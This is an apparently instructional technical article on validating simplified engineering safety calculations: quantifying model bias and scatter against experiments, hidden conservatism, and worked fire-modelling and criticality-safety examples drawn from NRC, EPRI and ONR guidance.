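# Validating simplified safety analyses and removing hidden conservatism, in engineered and learned systems

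## What a simplified safety calculation claims

A safety analysis calculates how a plant, structure or vehicle would respond to a fault or accident. Engineers use it to show that the response would stay within acceptable bounds, because they can seldom stage the accident at full scale. Nearly all these calculations simplify something. Engineers usually try to simplify in the safe direction, so that the calculated outcome is worse than the real one would be, but often nobody records how much worse. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear engineering, where regulators and operators have published guidance on it, but the problem arises in other fields too.

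### From a postulated event to a safety margin

A safety analysis can check whether an electrical cable would survive a cabinet fire in the same room. The fire is the postulated event, which the analyst assumes has happened. A model calculates the cable's temperature over time from the strength of the fire, the size of the room, the ventilation and the cable's position. The highest calculated temperature is the predicted value. The analyst compares it with the acceptance limit, the value that a safety-relevant quantity must not pass, which here is the temperature at which the cable fails. The difference between the two is the safety margin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the analysis of a whole reactor in much the same terms, with pressures, flow rates and radioactive releases as well as temperatures.

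*Nuclear Power Plant Fire Modeling Analysis Guidelines*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute published in 2012, gives figures for the cable. The cable fails at 330 °C and the model predicts a peak of 300 °C, so the model predicts that the cable will survive with a safety margin of 30 °C. But comparisons with fire experiments had shown that this model over-predicts the temperature rise of such objects by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 13%. The room starts at 20 °C, so the predicted rise is 280 °C. Dividing by 1.02 gives a rise of 275 °C, which puts the most likely cable temperature at about 295 °C, with a standard deviation of 36 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve, the real cable has a 16% chance of passing 330 °C.

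Even that figure assumes that the fire's heat release rate (its power) and the cable's failure temperature are known exactly. NRC and EPRI warn that in most cases the inputs are a larger source of uncertainty than the model, and the dominant input in fire analysis is the heat release rate. Their rule of thumb is that the cable's temperature rise is proportional to the heat release rate raised to the two-thirds power. A heat release rate about 16% higher than the analyst assumed would therefore use up the whole 30 °C margin.

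Engineers use "safety margin" for two distances, one from the predicted value to the limit and another from the limit to the point where the equipment fails. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls the term "fuzzy" for this reason. In the cable example, the second distance is assumed to be zero, but it would be 30 °C if a regulator had set the limit at 300 °C. ONR's *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (2024), the UK nuclear regulator's guidance to its inspectors, uses the term only for the distance from prediction to limit. This narrower usage is more practical because caution in a limit and caution in a calculation need separate evidence.

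### Simplified methods and their errors

A simplified method leaves out or approximates part of the physics to save effort. It is a shortcut if people assume it is adequate without checking. The simplest fire models are algebraic formulas that fit in a spreadsheet and return, for instance, a single temperature for the layer of hot gas under the ceiling. Zone models split the room into a few large volumes and run in minutes. Computational fluid dynamics models, the most detailed, split it into many small cells and track gas and heat through each one, which can take days or weeks for a complicated building. The 300 °C in the cable example came from a model of this last kind, and it still missed the measurements by 13% in a typical case.

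Bias is the systematic difference between a method's predictions and measurements. NRC and EPRI express it as a factor, which they obtain by comparing each model with fire experiments, and the factors can surprise. One set of spreadsheet formulas has a factor of 1.44 for the temperature rise of the hot layer, so on average it over-predicts by 44%. For the plume, the column of hot gas directly above the fire, the factor for the same set is 0.73, an under-prediction of about a quarter, although this second figure rests on a small number of measurements. An engineer who had learned from hot-layer calculations that these formulas were "conservative" would be wrong about a cable hanging over the cabinet. (The factors belong to model versions of about 2006; an analyst today would also check the supplement to the underlying study, NRC's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear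 Power Plant Applications* (2016).)

Finding a bias is part of validation, which means showing by comparison with measurements that a method is good enough for a stated use. ONR separates this from verification, which shows that the computer code correctly carries out the equations its developers specified. A fire model can pass verification and still predict fires badly if its equations leave out something that matters. Validation also depends on the use. The spreadsheet formulas may be good enough to rule out damage to a cable deep in the hot layer, where their estimates are too high, but not to rule out damage to one in the plume.

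Uncertainty is what remains unknown after all this, and NRC and EPRI sort it by origin. Parameter uncertainty comes from the inputs, such as the strength of the fire. Model uncertainty comes from approximations in the equations and in their numerical solution. Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model omits, as when a model of sprinkler activation neglects the condensation of water. Experiments can reveal the combined effect of model and completeness uncertainty, at least for conditions like those tested.

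### Conservatism and optimism

Bias shows up in measurements whether or not anyone intended it, whereas conservatism is the choice of a model, data or an assumption that should push the result to the safe side of the best estimate. The best estimate is the most realistic value the analyst can give. Optimism is a choice that pushes the result to the unsafe side.

The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide that UK nuclear operators wrote for their own use, gives the standard example. (A safety case is the documented argument that a facility is safe.) A conservative analysis of an accident may put a worker's radiation dose at 60 millisieverts (mSv) when the best estimate is 15 mSv. The analysis then overstates the expected dose by 45 mSv, or a factor of four. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the analyst had reason to doubt and what decision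 the result will inform. Both figures would pass an acceptance limit of, say, 100 mSv, but only the best estimate is below 20 mSv, a threshold the Forum uses elsewhere as an example.

A reader who finds only the 60 mSv in the safety case cannot tell any of this. The 45 mSv is then hidden conservatism, which means that it is unrecorded or unquantified, and users of the result do not know how much there is. Measuring it also requires a definition of the best estimate. The Safety Case Forum points out that the phrase could refer to the mean, the median or the most frequent value, and that these can differ widely in skewed distributions, which are common in dose calculations. It prefers the mean, which rises as the upper tail grows longer.

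Conservatism can also take the form of a fixed multiplier. Aerospace engineers design a structure to withstand the largest load they expect in service times a factor of safety. NASA's standard factor for the ultimate strength of metal structures is 1.4. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) traces the older aircraft factor of 1.5 to the 1930s, when the common aluminium alloy had an ultimate strength 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently, and calls the value arbitrary. The paper states that the factor covers ordinary variation in materials, workmanship and analysis, but not uncertainty about the external loads or a poor understanding of how the part fails. An engineer who knows the factor may therefore still not know how far the structure is from breaking.

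### Three ways to make the claim

An analyst can claim that a value stays below its limit by making worst-case assumptions, by giving a best estimate, or by giving a best estimate plus uncertainty. In the third approach, the analyst quantifies the uncertainties of a realistic calculation and adds them to the result. The table applies each approach to the cable. The stronger fire in the first row is an arbitrary pessimistic choice, and the allowance in the last row is 59 °C, enough to cover 95% of the model's scatter. The other figures follow from NRC and EPRI's example.

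| Approach | Fire | Treatment of the model | Cable temperature | Against the 330 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case assumptions | 25% stronger than expected | Prediction as it stands | about 345 °C | 15 °C over |
| Best estimate | As expected | Bias removed | about 295 °C | 35 °C under |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | As expected | Bias removed, allowance for scatter added | about 353 °C | 23 °C over |

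Here the "worst case" is less cautious than the quantified bound. The extra 25% on the fire is smaller than the allowance for the model's own scatter, so it leaves no margin for uncertainty about the fire itself. When many inputs are given pessimistic values, the conservatisms multiply and the worst case is usually the more cautious of the two, so the label on an approach doesn't determine how cautious its result is.

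Worst-case analysis was the norm in the early decades of nuclear power. It let engineers simplify, and it made up for what they did not know about the physics. ONR still says it keeps the cost of building and running a model low, but warns that excessive pessimism can give grossly unrealistic results. A more basic problem is that it can be hard to know which case is the worst. During a fire, for example, a closed door keeps heat in the room with the cable but may also starve the fire of air. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* points out more generally that in a non-linear process it is often impossible to foresee which of two situations is more conservative. The IAEA adds that conservative choices for different parameters can cancel each other out.

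A best estimate on its own suits questions about what will probably happen. UK practice favours it for probabilistic studies, which add up risks over many possible accidents, and for accidents more severe than the plant was designed to withstand. It is weak support for a claim that a limit will hold, because it doesn't show the chance of failure. The cable's best estimate passes comfortably even though the cable has a one-in-six chance of failing.

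Adding the uncertainty corrects this. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) dates the nuclear industry's move to such methods to the 1980s, when the NRC accepted procedures based on them. According to ONR, a realistic model with a statistical treatment of its uncertainties can demonstrate a larger margin than a set of pessimistic data. But this approach takes considerable resources, and an analyst who treats the uncertainties badly can get unreasonably optimistic results.

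Practice is more mixed than the three names suggest. The IAEA describes a common combination in which analysts run a realistic computer code with pessimistic starting conditions and assume that some safety equipment is unavailable. It now suggests the fully worst-case approach only where knowledge and experiments are scarce, but notes that older analyses may have used it. An engineer who takes over an old plant may well inherit conservative assumptions without the reasoning behind them.

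### Why conservatism goes unrecorded

The Safety Case Forum gives two main reasons for adopting a conservative approach: to address uncertainty, and for convenience.

Its example of the first is a liquid whose radioactivity varies. If the analyst uses the average, the calculated dose to a worker may fall just below a threshold such as 20 mSv even though the actual dose has a significant probability of exceeding it. At the top of the range, the liquid may also be radioactive enough to heat itself, which makes possible accident sequences that the analyst never considered. Conservatism against uncertainty matters most at such a cliff edge, a point beyond which a small change in conditions causes a large change in consequences.

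An analyst with a collection of sealed radioactive sources may treat each one as if it were as strong as the strongest, so that one calculation covers them all. The Forum recommends this, so long as it does not lead to unnecessarily burdensome rules for the weaker sources.

Analysts tend to document conservatism less when they add it for convenience than when they add it to cover a doubt. An analyst covering a doubt has to discuss it, since a reviewer is likely to ask about it. One who assumes, for simplicity, that every source is as strong as the strongest one has nothing to defend, because the result passes anyway. Years later, a new operation or a tighter requirement makes that assumption an obstacle. By then, as the Forum describes, it may be hidden because its author thought it inconsequential, and someone has to search the whole assessment to find it. The Forum advises identifying conservatisms,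 optimisms and uncertainties in the safety case from the start.

The reason for including a conservatism also determines what is needed to remove it. If it was included only for convenience, analysts can remove it by doing the work it saved. If it covered a real uncertainty, they can remove it only by replacing it with data or a quantified allowance. The Forum concedes that it is sometimes unclear which purpose a given conservatism served.

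### Two opposite errors

A simplified method may be less safe than its users believe. The Safety Case Forum describes a safety case author who knew of two fires in a facility within ten years, argued that the operators had since taken steps to prevent fires, and then used a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years. The recorded rate was one fire in five years, so the author had claimed that these steps made fires 2,000 times less frequent.

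A method may also overestimate risk without anyone knowing. In another of the Forum's cases, analysts overestimated the dose rate from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When staff brought fuel up the ramp to test the system, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock. The mistake cost money and damaged credibility, but excess caution can also cause physical harm. Extra safety equipment needs maintenance, which exposes workers to real doses to prevent an accident that the analysis exaggerated. A cumbersome safety case may also delay the dismantling of a hazardous facility.

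The same question arises in learned systems when engineers replace a slow calculation, such as a detailed fire simulation, with a model trained on its outputs. It also arises when a trained system bases its decisions on a correlation in its development data that may not hold elsewhere, and when engineers assess such a system by a simulator result or benchmark score instead of the safety property of interest, without measuring how far, or in which direction, the two differ.

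## Validating a simplified method against experiments

To validate a method, engineers first decide what they will use it to determine and how much depends on the result. Then they identify the physical processes that govern the result, choose experiments that exercise those processes, and measure the method's bias and scatter. Finally, they add an allowance for what the experiments could not show.

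### The question and the rigour it needs

Because validation depends on the use, the question has to specify the quantity, the place and the limit. For example, it could be whether the temperature of a cable above a particular cabinet will stay below 330 °C throughout the fire.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 40 (2018), which covers computer models of medical devices, provides a way to judge how much evidence the answer needs. Its principle, as given in ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, is that a model's credibility should match how much people rely on it as evidence. The standard measures this by model risk, the possibility that a model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk consists of model influence, which is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome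 of a wrong decision would be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar framework for physics-based models in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). FDA gives decision consequences that range from patient inconvenience to serious injury or death, and advises manufacturers to consider both the likelihood and severity of harm. In one example, a manufacturer combines model predictions with fatigue tests to estimate a device's safety factor under the worst expected load. The physical tests reduce the model's influence, so the model needs less supporting evidence than it would on its own.

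The same reasoning applies to the cable. If an engineer uses a fire model to decide which cable route to inspect first, a wrong prediction would waste a few days, and a handful of published comparisons may be enough support. If the model is the only evidence for leaving out a fire barrier around a cable that powers a shutdown pump, a wrong prediction could disable the pump, and the engineer needs everything described below.

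Engineers should also use model risk to set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. In slides on V&V 40 hosted by NIBIB, a US biomedical engineering institute, the risk assessment determines the credibility thresholds and guides the validation work. For the cable, a threshold might be at most a 5% chance that the real temperature exceeds the limit. If the validation plan is unachievable, the slides suggest redefining what the model is for. For instance, the engineer could add a physical test and rely less on the model for the decision.

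The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, takes a similar approach but considers more factors. In April 2026, its *Assurance of validity of data and models* replaced its 2024 guide on validation. Under what ONR calls a graded approach, inspectors match their scrutiny to the calculation's safety significance, novelty, complexity and uncertainty, and to the margin to the acceptance limit. They also weigh the time, trouble and money that further validation would take against the confidence it would add. Simple number-processing tools used to follow a fault in a spent fuel pool do not need the documentation that a complex reactor code needs.

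A large margin justifies lighter validation only if something independent of the method supports it, such as a simple upper bound on the heat available. The method being validated usually produced the margin, so an error in the method can make the margin wrong too. For example, a spreadsheet formula might put the cable at 150 °C, with a 180 °C margin, because it leaves out the hot layer under the ceiling.

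ONR also accepts that analysts who use conservative methods may be unable to quantify the uncertainty in detail, and that qualitative evidence of sufficient conservatism may then be appropriate. This is sensible for a small calculation, but it is also one way hidden conservatism enters a safety case.

### Ranking what governs the result

Experiments can validate the treatment of a process only if the tests include that process. Nuclear engineers therefore begin with a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), in which specialists list the physical processes that could affect the safety quantity and rank them by how strongly they affect it. The technique is part of CSAU, the NRC's procedure for quantifying the uncertainty of realistic calculations.

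The table below is an illustrative PIRT for a cable directly above a burning cabinet, with a spreadsheet formula as the method.

| Process | Effect on peak cable temperature | Treatment in the formula | Useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat release rate of the fire | High | The analyst enters it | Burns of similar cabinets |
| Hot gas rising in the plume | High | Included | Fires in large open spaces |
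| Hot layer warming the plume | High once the layer reaches the cable | Omitted | Fires in closed rooms |
| Heat passing into the cable | Medium | Omitted: cable assumed as hot as the gas | Heated cable samples |
| Smoke settling on walls | Low | Omitted | None for this question |

The third row is the dangerous one because the formula omits a process that makes the cable hotter. Assuming the cable is as hot as the gas is usually cautious, because a real cable takes time to heat up. The ranking also depends on the question. If the engineer wanted to know whether operators could see their way out of the room, smoke settling on the walls would rank first.

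NRC and EPRI give an example of the effect of such an omission. A widely used formula predicts the temperature of the ceiling jet, the thin stream of hot gas that spreads out under a ceiling. Its author developed it for open ceilings, where no hot layer builds up, and in a closed room it can under-predict the measured temperature by about 70%. An earlier spreadsheet library tried to correct this by adding the hot layer's temperature rise to the jet's, but the result over-predicted the rise by 84% on average. The correction replaced an optimistic error with a conservative one, and an engineer who knew only that the formula "allowed for the hot layer" could not have known the size of either.

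ONR advises operators to divide a long accident into phases and rank the processes in each, since the process that dominates in the first minute may not matter an hour later. When an operator submits a PIRT, ONR asks inspectors to consider who took part. A varied group is less likely to overlook something, but in a specialised area one person with deep knowledge may matter more. Many operators then set the ranked processes against the available tests in a matrix and score how well each process is validated. ONR finds the scores helpful for deciding where to look, but warns that they rest on judgement.

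The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005) puts the PIRT near the start of a longer process for developing and assessing an evaluation model, meaning all the computer codes, inputs and assumptions used to calculate a reactor accident. Developers first define the model's purpose, the safety quantities and the ranked phenomena. They next assemble the test data and check how well small experiments represent a full-size plant. Then they build or adapt the model. Finally, they assess it from the bottom up, by comparing each component with tests of its own phenomenon, and from the top down, by comparing the whole model with tests of a whole system. If the model falls short, they return to an earlier stage. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) also uses the guide to set out the elements of code validation.

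Developers who choose their tests before finishing the model cannot easily pick tests that favor it.

### Choosing the experiments

Engineers use two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon or a few. An integral test lets most of the relevant phenomena occur together, as they would in the plant.

The CAROLFIRE tests, in which researchers heated electrical cables until they failed, are close to a separate-effects test. NRC and EPRI used them to check a simple model that treats a cable as a uniform cylinder and ignores its internal structure. On average, the model predicted failure 10% too early, which is conservative, with a scatter of 11%. The measured failure times had an estimated scatter of 12%, so these tests could hardly have shown that a more elaborate model was better. The comparison did not test whether a fire model can supply the right gas temperature.

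Integral tests include the interactions between phenomena. For example, the plume formulas come from fires without a hot layer, and they under-predicted most of the measurements in one series of closed-room fires, where the layer had warmed the plume. However, errors in different parts of a model can cancel in an integral test, so the total can look right even when the parts are wrong. ONR therefore treats good agreement with integral tests as additional confidence, but still expects validation of the important individual phenomena. Integral tests also tend to be small because of their cost, so ONR recommended in 2024 that analysts compare a method with integral tests at several scales to see whether its accuracy holds as the scale grows.

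#### Tests used for tuning

Developers often tune a method by recalculating the same test with different inputs, options or meshes until the agreement is as good as they can make it. Agreement with that test is then guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the method works for other fires. ONR therefore wanted experiments used for tuning left out of the validation set. Under the 2026 guide, however, tuning can be reasonable if the operator documents the reasons for it.

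In the fire study, one of the hand formulas for rooms with mechanical ventilation agrees better than the alternative formula with a series of experiments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. NRC and EPRI explain that its developers had derived it from those same experiments. NRC and EPRI still included the series when they calculated the formula's published accuracy, so an analyst who wants to rely on that figure should first recalculate it without the Livermore data.

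#### Tests left out

An analyst can also make a method look better than it is by choosing tests it is known to pass. ONR called these "comfortable" experiments and told inspectors to ask why other relevant ones were missing. The 2026 guide describes this as cherry-picking, and under it analysts should document their reasons, as they should for tuning. Analysts who use statistical methods can also rerun the whole analysis until they get a favourable answer, according to the guide.

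The same rule appears in NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, a 2025 guide to validating calculations that show nuclear material cannot start an accidental chain reaction. The documentation should list the experiments the analyst excluded and justify each exclusion. Exclusions can be proper. In the fire study, for example, NRC and EPRI did not compare the hand formulas for room temperature with fires in rooms that had ceiling vents or irregular shapes, because the formulas cannot represent such rooms. Readers still need to know about this exclusion, because it means the hand formulas were tested against an easier set of experiments than the fluid-dynamics model, which was compared with all the data.

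#### Blind predictions

The best protection against both tuning and selection is to predict a result before seeing it. ONR distinguished three ways of doing this. In a pre-test calculation, the analyst predicts the outcome before the experiment and has to assume the starting conditions. In a blind calculation, the analyst usually works after the experiment and receives the actual starting conditions, but not the results. A double-blind calculation is a blind calculation for a facility that the analyst has never modelled.

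A blind calculation mainly tests the model, because the inputs are known. A pre-test calculation also tests the analyst's assumptions about inputs, which is closer to analysing a fire that has not happened. A double-blind calculation shows how much earlier success depended on familiarity with one facility. ONR's expectations seem to have softened. In 2024 it wanted validation reports to include blind or double-blind calculations "whenever possible", whereas in 2026 it describes them as favourable but "rarely performed in practice". An operator can still do a modest version with little effort, by having one engineer withhold the results of a few existing tests while another predicts them.

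#### When no suitable test exists

If experiments are not practicable, ONR may accept a comparison with another calculation method, developed independently and different enough in its physics or numerical methods to make the comparison worthwhile. Agreement between methods can still be weak evidence that they are right. In the fire study, two zone models, one American and one French, and a fluid-dynamics model over-predicted smoke concentration by average factors of 3.4, 3.7 and 2.6. Without measurements, an analyst would have seen rough agreement and might have concluded that all three models were right. NRC and EPRI suggest that the models may share an omission, the loss of smoke to walls and ceilings.

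### Measuring bias and scatter

The developers should freeze the method before the comparison begins. The NRC treats the code version, the physical data, many user options and the computer hardware as parts of the method, so a bias measured with one combination may not apply to another.

The 2016 supplement to the fire study is a good example of how to measure model error. It covers two libraries of hand formulas, the zone models CFAST and MAGIC, and the fluid-dynamics model FDS. NRC and EPRI give the number of experiments as 340 in the preface and "almost 500" in the conclusion, compared with 26 in the original 2007 study. They summarise each comparison with two numbers, the bias factor *d* and the relative scatter *s*, which is the standard deviation of the model's error as a fraction of the value.

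To calculate them, the analyst divides each predicted temperature rise by the measured one and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. Let *m* be the mean of these logarithms, *v* their variance, and *e* the relative scatter of the measurements. Then:

s² = v − e²

d = exp(m + s²/2 − e²/2)

Suppose five tests gave ratios of 1.33, 1.07, 1.22, 0.97 and 1.18 (illustrative values). The logarithms have a mean of 0.137 and a variance of 0.0149. For gas temperature, the study's value of *e* is 0.07, which covers instrument error and imperfect knowledge of the test conditions. Subtracting *e*² (0.0049) from the variance leaves 0.0100, so *s* is 0.10, and *d* is 1.15.

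Subtracting the measurement error *e* is fair because some of the disagreement between the model and the experiment may come from the thermometer. But it also gives the analyst an incentive to overestimate *e*, which would make the model look more consistent with the experiment than it is, so the estimate of *e* needs its own evidence.

The study's results for the rise in hot-layer temperature are below, with *d* first and *s* second. The study tested two hand formulas for mechanically ventilated rooms.

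| Method | Natural ventilation | Mechanical ventilation | No ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | 1.17, 0.15 | 1.29, 0.32 and 1.18, 0.25 | 1.04, 0.37 |
| CFAST | 1.21, 0.38 | 1.13, 0.23 | 0.99, 0.24 |
| MAGIC | 1.13, 0.33 | 1.04, 0.15 | 1.07, 0.16 |
| FDS | 1.02, 0.07 | 1.14, 0.20 | 1.16, 0.11 |

Nearly all the bias factors are above 1, so these methods tend to over-predict the temperature of the hot layer. The hand formulas over-predict by less than the 44% that one set of them showed in the older tests. Part of that change comes from new model versions and different experiments, and NRC and EPRI caution against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons.

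A bias factor close to 1 can also hide errors that cancel. The hand formula for unventilated rooms has a factor of 1.04, but it over-predicted one series of experiments and under-predicted another, in rooms of very different shape, and the two errors nearly cancelled. For a room like those in the under-predicted series, an engineer would get an optimistic result. The only sign of this in the table is the scatter of 0.37. Plotting the ratio against room size, fire size and ventilation would show the problem directly. Criticality analysts do something similar when they test whether the bias varies with some property of the system.

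The scatters are not strictly comparable between methods, because the methods were not all tested against the same fires. In naturally ventilated rooms, part of the scatter for the zone models CFAST and MAGIC comes from a series of fires in a room with large ceiling vents, where they clearly over-predicted the temperatures. The hand formula was not tested against that series, which is partly why it appears far more consistent. For a plain room with a door, the zone models may be better than the table suggests.

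### From bias and scatter to a chance of failure

An analyst can use *d* and *s* to turn a single prediction into a probability of exceeding the limit. If the method predicts a temperature rise *M*, the study assumes that the true rise follows a normal distribution with mean *M/d* and standard deviation *s × M/d*. The probability is the share of that distribution above the limit.

Take a room at 20 °C, a cable that fails at 330 °C and a predicted rise of 260 °C. The prediction puts the cable at 280 °C, and the true rise would have to exceed 310 °C for the cable to fail. Using illustrative values of 1.15 for *d* and 0.10 for *s*:

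- The mean is 260 / 1.15 = 226 °C.
- The standard deviation is 0.10 × 226 = 22.6 °C.
- The failure point lies (310 − 226) / 22.6 = 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.
- The chance of exceeding it is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If *d* is 0.90 and everything else stays the same, the mean becomes 289 °C and the standard deviation 28.9 °C. The failure point is then 0.73 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of failure is about 0.23. Both methods predicted 280 °C and reported a margin of 50 °C, but the method with *d* = 0.90 is about 2,000 times more likely to be wrong about whether the cable survives.

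The next table repeats the calculation with the published values for naturally ventilated rooms and adds one of the hand formulas for the plume. It assumes that the cable becomes as hot as the gas around it and that each method predicts the same 260 °C rise.

| Method and quantity | *d* | *s* | Mean rise | Standard deviation | Chance of passing 330 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula, hot layer | 1.17 | 0.15 | 222 °C | 33 °C | 0.4% |
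| CFAST, hot layer | 1.21 | 0.38 | 215 °C | 82 °C | 12% |
| MAGIC, hot layer | 1.13 | 0.33 | 230 °C | 76 °C | 15% |
| FDS, hot layer | 1.02 | 0.07 | 255 °C | 18 °C | 0.1% |
| Hand formula, plume | 0.80 | 0.33 | 325 °C | 107 °C | 56% |

CFAST has the most conservative bias in the table, but a cable assessed with it still has a 12% chance of failing, compared with 0.1% for FDS, which has almost no bias. Conservatism on average is a poor guide to safety when the scatter is large, because over-predictions in some fires don't protect the cable in a fire that the model under-predicts. Against a threshold of 5%, the hand formula for the hot layer and FDS would pass, and the two zone models would not. The plume formula would fail by a wide margin, because a cable it predicts to be 50 °C below its limit is more likely than not to fail.

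New tests can also change the verdict on an old calculation. The older accuracy figures for FDS gave the cable with a predicted peak of 300 °C a 16% chance of failure. For the temperature of such objects, the 2016 supplement gives 0.99 and 0.17, which raises the chance to 29%. (NRC and EPRI print 0.40 as the answer to this example, but their own formula and inputs give 0.29, so it is worth redoing published arithmetic before copying it into a safety case.)

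Very small probabilities like 1 in 10,000 are suspect because they depend on the far tail of a normal distribution, where a validation exercise has few or no data. In some of the study's comparisons, the errors were visibly not normal. The calculation also treats *d* and *s* as known exactly. If they were estimated from the five tests above, the 95% confidence interval for the total scatter would be about 7% to 35%. With a scatter of 35% and the same bias, the chance of failure would be about 14%.

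### Allowing for what the tests missed

The fire study's bias and scatter describe the method's errors in tests where the analysts knew the heat release rate. They don't cover errors in the rate that analysts have to assume for a future fire. The predicted temperature rise varies with the two-thirds power of the heat release rate, so if the rate were 20% higher than assumed, the predicted rise would increase from 260 °C to 294 °C. In the favourable example, with *d* at 1.15, the chance of failure would increase from 0.0001 to 0.016.

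Criticality safety has an explicit place for such gaps. Analysts calculate the neutron multiplication factor, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. At 1, a chain reaction sustains itself, and below 1 it dies out. The analysts do not simply require a calculated value below 1. They set an upper subcritical limit, which in an illustrative case might be:

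| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Critical state | 1.000 |
| Bias (the method under-predicts by this much) | − 0.005 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | − 0.010 |
| Administrative margin | − 0.050 |
| **Upper subcritical limit** | **0.935** |

A storage rack with a calculated factor of 0.930 would pass, and one at 0.940 would not, although both are well below 1.

Analysts estimate the bias from critical experiments, which are laboratory assemblies brought to a factor of almost exactly 1. Scientists have carried out thousands of them, so the true value is known unusually well. The uncertainty in the bias reflects the scatter among the chosen experiments, and analysts enlarge it to reach a stated level of confidence. The NRC notes that this uncertainty is often much larger than the bias, as it is here.

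The administrative margin is a fixed reserve added on top of the statistics because the statistics can be wrong without anyone noticing. Analysts commonly test whether experimental results follow a normal distribution before using formulas that assume it. NRC checked six such tests by drawing 1,000 samples of 50 results from a skewed distribution, for which the normal formulas would understate the multiplier in the uncertainty allowance by about 50%. The most sensitive test detected the skew in only 32% of the samples. With 250 results per sample, it detected the skew in 96%. The uncertainty allowance may therefore be much too small even when a set of 50 experiments passes a normality test.

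Known gaps in the experimental data call for a separate allowance. Spent nuclear fuel contains fission products that few critical experiments include, so analysts cannot use those experiments to check how well the method treats them. The analyst might subtract a further 0.003 for this, which would lower the limit to 0.932. Keeping this allowance separate from the administrative margin lets a later analyst remove it when someone performs the missing experiment. NRC also states that additional margin cannot make up for a poorly described system or an inaccurate calculation.

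The table assumed a bias in the unsafe direction, which the analyst must subtract. If the method over-predicted the multiplication factor by 0.005, the analyst could in principle raise the limit by that amount, to 0.945. Criticality analysts usually set a favourable bias to zero instead, which gives a limit of 0.940.

One reason is that a method that over-predicts on average may not over-predict in the case being analysed. CFAST, for example, over-predicted smoke concentration by a factor of 3.4 on average, but mostly because of fires in closed rooms, where the zone models' predictions were three to five times too high. With the door open, their predictions were close to the measurements. An engineer who divided an open-door prediction by 3.4 would be removing conservatism that did not exist, and would tell operators to expect less than a third of the smoke they would encounter.

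An apparent over-prediction may also come from the experiments. FDS over-predicted the hot-layer temperature in unventilated rooms by 16%. NRC and EPRI attribute some of its inaccuracy there to missing information about how quickly the experimenters had increased the fuel flow. Any over-prediction this caused comes from incomplete test records and will not appear in a calculation with better inputs.

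Crediting a favourable bias that does not exist is also a worse mistake than ignoring a real one. It leaves the rack closer to criticality than anyone believes, whereas ignoring a real bias means the operator stores a little less material in each rack.

The fire method does not follow this convention, because dividing the prediction by *d* credits a favourable bias in full. In the example with a predicted rise of 260 °C, setting *d* to 1 instead of 1.15 would raise the chance of failure from 0.0001 to 0.027. The full correction is reasonable when the aim is a realistic probability, as in risk studies, and the tests closely resemble the case at hand. For a claim that a limit will not be exceeded, setting *d* to 1 is easier to defend, unless the analyst can explain physically why the method over-predicts and show that the same cause applies in the plant.

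An analyst who declines to credit a favourable bias adds a conservatism of 34 °C in the cable example and 0.005 in the criticality example. The analyst knows the amount when making this choice and can record it in one line of the validation report.

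## Checking that a method is used within its tested range

Validation measures a method's bias and scatter only for conditions like those tested. Before using those figures for a new case, an engineer must check that the case lies within the tested range. For fire models, this can also be a formal requirement. The NRC points out in its fire study that the US fire protection standard NFPA 805 allows engineers to apply a fire model only within its limitations.

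### Describing the range

Few real buildings match a laboratory, which limits the value of simply listing the lowest and highest value of each input in the tests, such as the power of the fire and the height of the room. *A Way to Characterize the Range of Validity of a Fire Model* (McGrattan and Myers, 2011) gives the example of a warehouse with a 10 m ceiling, sprinklers and roof vents. There is probably no experiment exactly like it, and a new one would cost too much.

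NRC and EPRI therefore described the fires in their study by dimensionless groups, which are ratios whose units cancel. Two fires with similar ratios should behave similarly even if one is much larger, so a test in a small room can be evidence about a large one. One of these groups is the fire Froude number, Q*, which compares the fire's power with the width of its base:

Q* = Q / (ρ c T √(gD) D²)

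Q is the peak heat release rate, D is the diameter of the fire's base, g is gravity, and ρ, c and T are the density, specific heat and absolute temperature of the surrounding air. At 20 °C, with Q in kilowatts and D in metres, Q* is about Q / (1,100 × D^2.5). Most accidental fires have a Q* of around 1, though a brush fire has a much lower value and a burning oil well a much higher one.

Three other quantities complete the check:

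- The fire's length scale is D* = (Q / 1,100)^0.4, in metres.
- The flame height is 3.7 D* − 1.02 D.
- The equivalence ratio, φ, is Q / (13,100 × the oxygen entering the room in kilograms per second). Above 1, the fire needs more oxygen than the incoming air supplies.

FRI3D's *FDS Validation (NUREG 1934 Appendix A)*, a page from a fire-software vendor, gives the dimensions of a control room that NRC and EPRI use as a reference case: 24.6 m by 16.2 m by 5.2 m. The fire in one of the room's cabinets peaks at 702 kW. The table adds three illustrative assumptions: the fire is 0.6 m across, fans bring in 1 m³ of air per second, and the cable of interest runs under the ceiling 4 m from the fire. The last column lists values for one series of experiments in McGrattan and Myers's list, with fires of 350 to 2,200 kW in a room 4 m high.

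| Group | Control room | NIST/NRC tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fire Froude number, Q* | 2.3 | 0.3–1.9 |
| Flame height / ceiling height | 0.48 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Equivalence ratio, φ | 0.19 | 0.04–0.7 |
| Ceiling height / D* | 6.2 | 3.1–6.5 |
| Distance along ceiling / ceiling height | 0.77 | 0.3–2.0 |
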